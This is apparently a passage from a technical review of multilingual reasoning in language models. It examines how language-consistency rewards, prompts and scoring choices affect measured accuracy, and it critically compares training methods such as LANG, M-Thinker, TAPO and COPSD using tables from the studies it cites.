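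### Prompts that change more than the language

A prompt that specifies a reasoning language can lower accuracy even if the language doesn't change. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary language instruction with the inserted opening sentence that Qi and colleagues had used. On English MGSM questions, the inserted sentence lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's 14B distilled model from 93% to 84%, although the model reasoned in English both times. It did not change the English scores of the 32B and 70B distilled models.

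On French questions, the inserted sentence lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 88% to 54%, even though only 31% of the sentences in its traces were in French. Qwen3-14B's share of French sentences rose from almost zero to 78%, but its accuracy fell by just 3 points. Reasoning in French is therefore unlikely to explain most of Qwen3-32B's loss.

Researchers can check whether a prompt itself lowers accuracy by using it to request the language the model would have used anyway. Because the language doesn't change, any loss comes from the prompt. Wu and colleagues' results on English and Chinese questions provided this check. Hard masks need a similar one because blocking tokens can itself disrupt a trace.

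The requested answer format can also change the apparent cost. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, all 12 fine-tuned models scored lower than the original model on commonsense questions, by about 3 points, when they had to write out their reasoning. When asked for only a letter, they scored 1.7 points higher than the original. The letter-only format isn't suitable for every task, since it reduced the original model's logic score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

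Sampling settings can also affect the measured accuracy loss. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature could alter accuracy by up to 15 points, and they recommend using the best setting for each model. If a developer adds a language reward and then tests the model at a temperature chosen for the old version, retuning the temperature may remove some of the measured loss.

### How researchers score consistency

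The simplest way to measure language consistency is to count characters by script. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* removed code and mathematical markup, then divided the number of Greek letters by the total number of Greek and Latin letters. This works well for telling Greek from English but can't distinguish English from French or Swahili, which also use the Latin alphabet.

Researchers use trained classifiers to distinguish languages that share a script. Many use fastText, an open-source text classifier that estimates the probability of each language from words and short sequences of letters. Mistral used a fastText classifier for its language reward, and Zhao and colleagues used another, GlotLID, on each sentence. Such classifiers are less reliable on very short passages, where a name or technical term may make up most of the text.

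Zhao and colleagues also classified individual tokens, which gave much lower scores than classifying sentences. When DeepSeek's 14B model answered English MGSM questions with a language instruction, 89% of its sentences were classified as English but only 38% of its tokens were. For French, the figures were 98% and 14%. The token scores are low mostly because a single token is often too short for a classifier to identify its language.

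*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena* instead assigns one language to each trace and reports the share of traces that match the requested language. This score is easy to interpret when a model switches languages completely, but it doesn't detect small amounts of mixing. If a language reward removed only scattered English phrases, the score wouldn't change, and any accuracy loss would seem to come with no improvement in consistency.

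A strict threshold can have the opposite effect. When the original Qwen model in the Greek study answered Greek questions, the median Greek share of its traces was 0.33, and none of 1,000 traces reached the 0.9 required to count as Greek. The model's consistency was therefore about one-third by median share but zero by the threshold. Counting the final answer as part of the trace can also change the score. After the researchers removed a required Greek answer line, the share of another model's traces classified as English rose from 44.8% to 49.5%.

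Formulas and code can also count as English whatever language the model is using. If an 800-word Chinese trace includes a 200-word draft program, the target word ratio may be 0.75 instead of 1. Under DeepSeek's formula, including the program would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points.

Nobody has published a test of whether this caused the coding loss in DeepSeek's ablation. The explanation holds only if the model trained on coding problems with a target language other than English. If the target was English, keywords and variable names would have raised the model's language-consistency reward. DeepSeek could settle the question by repeating the ablation with code removed before the word count.

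### Why mixed traces can look worse

Reasoning models tend to abandon the requested language on harder problems, and the shift can be abrupt. The table gives results from *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena* for DeepSeek's 7B distilled model on the lowest level of PolyMath (school mathematics) and the next one (high-school and university problems).

| Language | Consistent traces, low → medium (%) | Accuracy, low → medium (%) |
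|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9 → 1.6 | 47.5 → 50.9 |
| Swahili | 89.9 → 1.9 | 4.5 → 35.7 |
| Telugu | 99.2 → 11.7 | 22.9 → 41.9 |

In all three languages, accuracy rose on harder problems as the model stopped using the requested language. The paper attributes this to the model switching to a language it handles better, which fits the capacity explanation. Not every case looks like this. The same model's consistency in Russian fell only from 97.1% at the lowest difficulty level to 86.7% at the highest, and a larger Qwen3 model did not reason in Arabic at any level.

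The 7B model's consistency in Bengali was nearly 98% on the easiest problems and almost zero on the next level. Its average over all four levels was 26.2%, which hides this drop. A test with only easy problems could suggest that the model needs no language reward, and one with only hard problems that it can't reason in Bengali at all.

Problem difficulty affects both language mixing and accuracy, so a simple comparison of mixed and unmixed traces can be badly misleading. In an invented example, a model solves 80% of 100 easy problems and 40% of 100 hard ones, whether or not it mixes languages. It keeps to one language on 90 of the easy problems and 10 of the hard ones, and mixes languages on the rest.

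| | Unmixed traces correct | Mixed traces correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| Hard problems | 4 of 10 | 36 of 90 |
| All problems | 76% | 44% |

Mixing appears to lower accuracy by 32 points, though it has no effect on any problem. Even if mixing raised accuracy by 10 points on both easy and hard problems, mixed traces would score only 54% overall, still 22 points below unmixed traces.

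Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes this confound, but if a model tends to switch languages after it gets stuck, the mixed-language attempts will still fail more often, even if switching helps. Only experiments that change the language the model reasons in avoid both confounds.

### Separating the question from the trace

Comparisons between languages often change both the question and the trace. In an early test, the Greek researchers' fine-tuned model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones. When they kept the questions and answer language the same and changed only the language of the trace, accuracy was an insignificant 1.4 points higher with Greek traces. They attribute the original gap to an easier mix of questions in the English test.

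In the 2026 version of their study, Zhao and colleagues separated the two by swapping traces. They gave DeepSeek's 14B model an MGSM question in one language with a trace it had written for the same question in another, and asked for only the final answer. One set of traces came from runs that used the inserted sentence to make the model reason in the question's language. They also translated those traces into English, which changed their language but was meant to preserve their content. Another set came from runs with an ordinary language instruction, which the model often failed to follow.

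The table gives accuracy in percentages.

| Source of the trace | English question | Swahili question | Telugu question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question, inserted sentence | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| Swahili question, inserted sentence | 33 | 26 | 28 |
| The same Swahili traces, translated into English | 35 | 28 | 30 |
| Telugu question, inserted sentence | 41 | 37 | 38 |
| The same Telugu traces, translated into English | 37 | 34 | 34 |
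| Telugu question, ordinary instruction | 39 | 34 | 32 |

The content of the trace made by far the largest difference. Replacing a Swahili trace with an English one raised accuracy on Swahili questions from 26% to 85%, while keeping the Swahili trace and asking the question in English raised it only to 33%. The trace matters so much partly because a finished trace usually contains an answer that the model can copy. When Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of German traces, accuracy on German questions fell by 61 points.

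Translating the traces into English had little effect. It raised accuracy with Swahili traces by 0 to 3 points, depending on the question language, but lowered it with Telugu traces by 2 to 4 points for ten of the eleven question languages. Zhao and colleagues write that translation usually helped both, but their figure contradicts this for Telugu. The model seems to have made its mistakes while producing the Swahili and Telugu traces, and translation couldn't correct them.

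The language of the trace may not have caused those errors either. With the ordinary instruction, 2% of sentences in the traces for Telugu questions were in Telugu, compared with 82% with the inserted sentence. When paired with English questions, the two sets of traces led to similar accuracy, at 39% and 41%. If reasoning in Telugu were the main difficulty, the mostly Telugu traces should have led to much lower accuracy. The errors more likely occurred because the model misunderstood many of the Telugu questions.

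The scores before any swapping complicate this account. When the model wrote both the trace and the answer to Telugu questions, it scored 40% with the ordinary instruction and 28% with the inserted sentence. The score with the inserted sentence rose to 38% when the model answered again from the same traces, so some of the 12-point difference may have come from writing or extracting the answer.

The German results are further evidence of a problem at that stage. With identical English traces, the model scored 85% on Swahili questions but only 70% on German ones, even though it almost certainly understands German better. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this difference. Checking the German answers by hand would show whether the model answered incorrectly or the scoring program misread correct answers.

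## Training methods meant to remove the cost

Several groups have tried to train models to reason in the user's language as accurately as they would in English. If better training restores accuracy while the trace stays in the target language, the accuracy loss depends on how well the model has learned to reason in that language, as the capacity explanation predicts, and is not an unavoidable result of consistency.

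### What a closed gap requires

A new method can beat ordinary training with a language-consistency reward and still leave the model less accurate than one allowed to reason in English. To show that the gap has closed, researchers need to compare against a model that could reason in English and was trained on the same problems, with the same amount of computation and outside help. They also need hard test problems, because the accuracy loss is often small on grade-school ones.

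The choice of score also affects how well these methods appear to work. Zhang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues mainly use what could be called consistent accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the whole response is in the question's language. This score suits a model trained to stay in that language, but it understates how often an unconstrained model answers correctly. After GRPO without a language reward, Fan and colleagues' 7B Qwen model got 28.9% of the answers right on MMATH, but its consistent accuracy was 3.3%. Almost any method would appear to be a large improvement over that baseline. The informative comparison is between the constrained model's consistent accuracy and the unconstrained model's ordinary accuracy.

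MMATH is hard enough for this purpose. Of its 374 problems, 63 come from AIME and CNMO and the rest from MATH500. Both research groups average the scores of the subsets, so the competition problems count for far more of the final score than their share of the problems. If the subsets are the four original sources, each of the 15 problems from AIME 2025 is worth 1.7 points of the final score, so differences of a few points in a single language could easily be noise.

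### LANG and temporary hints

A consistency reward rewards a model for using the right language but doesn't show it how to solve problems in that language. For LANG, Fan and colleagues translated problems and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces into nine languages, then put the beginning of each trace in the training prompt as a hint. The model had to finish the solution in the same language to earn the all-or-nothing reward.

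In a pilot experiment, they kept a fixed share of the solution in the prompt throughout training. The model earned more reward than under ordinary GRPO but did worse on the test, where it had no hints, and its longer responses were mostly repetition. LANG therefore withdraws the hints gradually. At training step t, the share of the trace in the prompt is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

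where T is the step at which hints end. For a 2,000-token trace, the prompt contains all 2,000 tokens at the start, about 1,700 a quarter of the way through, 1,000 at the halfway point and 290 at three quarters.

T differs between high-, medium- and low-resource languages. For each group, LANG tracks the share of questions on which at least one rollout has a positive advantage, and it stops giving hints once a moving average of that share reaches a threshold. LANG therefore gives hints for longer in languages in which the model rarely succeeds.

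The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMATH, in percentages. Vietnamese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish were not among the training languages.

| Language | Free GRPO, accuracy | Language reward, consistent accuracy | LANG, consistent accuracy | LANG minus free GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 27.1 | 24.3 | 26.3 | −0.8 |
| Thai | 27.4 | 23.6 | 28.5 | +1.1 |
| French | 31.6 | 28.2 | 31.1 | −0.5 |
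| Japanese | 25.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 | +2.5 |
| Chinese | 28.3 | 24.7 | 22.5 | −5.8 |
| English | 31.1 | 30.2 | 32.1 | +1.0 |
| Vietnamese | 28.7 | 25.2 | 30.1 | +1.4 |
| Korean | 31.3 | 24.9 | 24.5 | −6.8 |
| Portuguese | 27.9 | 29.2 | 32.2 | +4.3 |
| Spanish | 30.2 | 27.8 | 31.2 | +1.0 |
| Average | 28.9 | 26.3 | 28.6 | −0.3 |

On average, LANG nearly matches the free model, although the gap to close was only 2.6 points. Its two large deficits, in Chinese and Korean, have different causes. In Chinese, LANG's ordinary accuracy was 28.4%, the same as the free model's, so the loss comes from correct answers that failed the language check. In Korean, its ordinary accuracy was only 25.2%, so it solved fewer problems than the free model.

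This comparison passes two parts of the test, because the free model could use English and the problems were hard. The free model also trained on the same questions, but without hints. With English hints, it might again have scored higher than LANG. LANG scored a point higher than the free model even in English, where the language requirement should not reduce accuracy, so the hints may help for reasons unrelated to language. The result shows that extra teaching can offset the accuracy loss, but not that the language requirement has stopped causing it.

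The teacher doesn't seem to need R1's mathematical ability. LANG still averaged 28.5% with traces from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, which suggests the hints mainly show the model how to write a solution in the target language. With a small open translation model, the average fell to 25.1%, below the 26.3% for the language reward without hints, although Fan and colleagues conclude that LANG doesn't rely heavily on translation quality.

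LANG is also sensitive to the threshold for stopping hints. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 reduced LANG's PolyMath score in high-resource languages from 25.1% to 17.8%, below the 23.2% achieved with the language reward alone. Fan and colleagues compared thresholds on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so LANG's lead may partly come from choosing the threshold that scored best on them.

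LANG's reported 24.1% improvement on MMATH over GRPO with the language reward is weak evidence that it closes the accuracy gap, because the figure averages relative gains over four models. For the three Qwen models, the gains were 5% to 9%, or 0.9 to 2.3 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 77%, but only because the language reward alone had lowered consistent accuracy from 10.5% to 6.5%. LANG raised it to 11.5%, one point above the untrained model.

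The 3B Qwen model scored 17.7%, below the 19.0% of its unconstrained counterpart. This comparison is doubtful because the published tables give LANG a higher consistent accuracy (19.5%) than ordinary accuracy (14.8%) in Thai, which is impossible.

On PolyMath, which gives the hardest problems the most weight, the 7B model scored 15.6% with LANG and 14.5% with free GRPO. But the free model mostly kept to the question's language on this benchmark, so the average is weak evidence of how giving up English affects accuracy. Among the three languages that the free model did largely abandon, LANG scored 0.6 points higher in Thai, but 4.7 points lower in Bengali and 3.1 points lower in Swahili.

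### M-Thinker and agreement with English reasoning

Zhang and colleagues train M-Thinker with their strict language reward and a second reward for agreement between the model's target-language reasoning trace and its own English reasoning. For each training question, the model also answers the English version eight times, and one correct trace becomes the reference. DeepSeek-V3 then scores how closely the intermediate results in the target-language trace match those in the reference, from 0 to 1.

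A correct answer in the right language and format now scores 1 plus the agreement score, and the strict reward's other scores don't change. In the earlier group of four, an agreement score of 0.8 changes the rewards from 1, 0, −1 and −1 to 1.8, 0, −1 and −1. The trace with a wrong answer in the target language then has an advantage of only +0.04, compared with +0.30 under the strict reward alone, so GRPO almost stops reinforcing it.

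M-Thinker's gains seem to depend on the quality of the comparison with English reasoning, not just on larger rewards for correct answers. When a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored the agreement, correct answers still earned between 1 and 2, but consistent accuracy in the five training languages was 31.7%, the same as with no agreement reward. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, it was 35.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

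M-Thinker trains in two rounds. Before each round, the model attempts every candidate question eight times, and Zhang and colleagues keep the questions it gets right on some attempts but not all. This avoids many of the groups in which language alone would determine the update. The free model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the first round's questions, but it had no second round.

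The table compares M-Thinker's consistent accuracy on MMATH with the free model's ordinary accuracy, in percentage points. The second column gives the percentage of the 7B model's responses that were entirely in the question's language before reinforcement learning.

| Language | Consistent at start, 7B | 7B gap, round 1 | 7B gap, round 2 | 1.5B gap, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.6 | −5.2 | −0.1 | −4.8 |
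| Portuguese | 21.5 | −2.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Japanese | 13.7 | −12.8 | −6.2 | −5.6 |
| Thai | 4.1 | −11.1 | −5.6 | −8.9 |
| Korean | 0.6 | −13.1 | −9.3 | −17.3 |
| Average | 14.1 | −8.9 | −4.3 | −7.5 |

The first round is the fairer comparison. In that round, M-Thinker did better than the small language bonus modelled on Mistral's, which used the same questions. In Japanese, for example, M-Thinker's consistent accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 46.5% for the bonus. But M-Thinker was still 8.9 points behind the free model on average.

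The second round appears to halve that gap, and French and Portuguese catch up completely. Much of this improvement may come from the extra training. The second round also raised M-Thinker's accuracy in English, which wasn't a training language, from 67.9% to 71.9% (3.9 points before rounding), compared with an average gain of 4.7 points in the five training languages. If a second round had helped the free model as much as it helped M-Thinker in English, the average gap would still be about 8 points.

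Zhang and colleagues say that their method almost overcomes the trade-off between consistency and accuracy. They base this on a comparison with the models before training. The 7B model's accuracy in the five languages was 58.6% before training, and M-Thinker's consistent accuracy reached 61.7%. But free training raised accuracy to 65.9%, so M-Thinker improved on the original model without closing the gap with free training.

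Fan and colleagues tried the M-Thinker method on their own models and found no benefit. With it, their 7B Qwen model reached a consistent accuracy of 24.4% on MMATH, below the 26.3% for GRPO with only a language reward, and the 3B model also did worse. They used different training problems for M-Thinker, so this isn't a clean replication, but the results are a reason to doubt that the agreement reward helps in general.

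### Translating the question first

Neither a language reward nor an English trace helps a model that misreads the question. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) give an example in *TAPO* from a 3B Qwen model they trained with GRPO on Swahili problems. The question asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 blue bolts and half as many white ones. The model's English trace is about bird cages, but it halves the 2, adds the result to the original 2 and correctly answers 3. A correctness reward fully reinforces this trace even though the model misunderstood almost every noun.

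TAPO gives the model a separate reward for understanding the question. The model translates the question into English, then solves it in English. A scoring program compares the translation with the original English question, and GRPO calculates one advantage for the translation and another for the reasoning. The reasoning tokens receive only the reasoning advantage, so a clumsy translation doesn't penalize a sound solution. The translation tokens receive a weighted average of both advantages, with three quarters of the weight on the reasoning advantage.

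On Swahili MGSM questions, the model's accuracy was 39.0% after ordinary GRPO with English reasoning, 40.9% when it also had to translate first, and 49.0% with TAPO. TAPO's gain over ordinary GRPO was only 1.7 points in Telugu, and in Japanese accuracy fell by 1.9 points. All of these models reasoned in English, so this is a fair comparison with ordinary English reasoning, but it doesn't measure the accuracy lost by reasoning in the target language. MGSM also covers only grade-school math.

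After ordinary GRPO, the model solved 89.4% of the problems when they were posed in English but only 39.0% when they were posed in Swahili, although it reasoned in English both times. Even if it could reason in Swahili with no loss of accuracy, Swahili speakers would still get accuracy about 50 points lower than English speakers do.

Kang and Kim (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*. Their model learns to request an English translation only when it is likely to misread the original, and Qwen3-4B averaged 8.4 points more with this method than with standard GRPO. The method again improves accuracy by bringing in English. *MMATH* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that fine-tuning on English traces also raises performance while the answers stay in the user's language. Such fine-tuning may be the cheaper solution for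 a developer who only needs readable answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use translation to improve reasoning in the question's language in *Self-Improving Multilingual Long Reasoning via Translation-Reasoning Integrated Training*. In the training loop outlined in the project's code repository, NJUNLP's *TRIT*, the model practises on questions translated into other languages.

### Feedback on every token

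Crosslingual on-policy self-distillation (COPSD) keeps the trace in the target language but replaces the reward with much more detailed feedback. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given a question in, say, Zulu and writes a solution in Zulu. The teacher is the same model with the English question and a correct English solution added to its prompt. At each point in the student's solution, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

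Suppose the student is about to write how many eggs are left, and it gives 12 a probability of 0.6 and 15 a probability of 0.2. The teacher, which has the English solution, gives 15 a probability of 0.9. The update makes 15 more likely at that point, even if the student's final answer is wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 500 problems translated into 17 African languages. They kept the reasoning in each language by inserting an opening phrase during both training and testing. The table shows pass@12 on a human-translated version of MGSM, averaged over the languages.

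| Model | Before training | GRPO | COPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 | 9.2 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 | 19.2 | 23.6 |

GRPO barely changed the scores, which is expected when correct rollouts are rare. COPSD did better, but every model in the table had to reason in the target language. Without a model that was free to use English, we can't tell how much of the language gap COPSD closed. The scores are also low, given that the models had 12 attempts at each grade-school problem.

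Some of the improvement came from formatting. The models had to put their answers in a box within 4,096 tokens, and during training, pass@12 rose and fell with the share of responses that did so. This may also explain why, in Swahili, COPSD raised the 4B model's score by only 0.8 points on the grade-school test but by 32.0 on PolyMath's medium level. Better Swahili reasoning should have helped on both. On longer problems, the original model may have reached the token limit or repeated itself more often. COPSD reduced repetition, at least in the 1.7B model.

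### Which languages remain behind

M-Thinker's remaining gaps correspond fairly closely to how often the model used each language before training. The 7B model's gaps closed in French and Portuguese, which it had used most, and its largest remaining gap is in Korean, which it had almost never used. The 1.5B model shows much the same pattern. LANG's largest real deficit on MMATH is also in Korean, which was not one of its training languages.

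This fits the capacity explanation if capacity means how much a model has been trained to reason in a language, rather than how much text in that language it has been trained on. Fan and colleagues class Korean as medium-resource and Thai as low-resource, yet both methods leave a larger gap in Korean than in Thai. Training in reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, since LANG matched the free model in Vietnamese, Portuguese and Spanish without being trained on them.

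The closed accuracy gaps are weaker evidence against the search explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' models that were free to choose their language had shifted to reasoning in English, so M-Thinker only had to match English reasoning.

Earlier stages of training may limit what these methods can achieve. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape et al., 2025) compared English and target-language reasoning in nine languages. Target-language reasoning lagged behind English even in larger models, most of all on tasks that need many steps. Adding a specialised reasoning stage to pretraining improved English reasoning but made target-language reasoning worse, while broad multilingual pretraining improved both.
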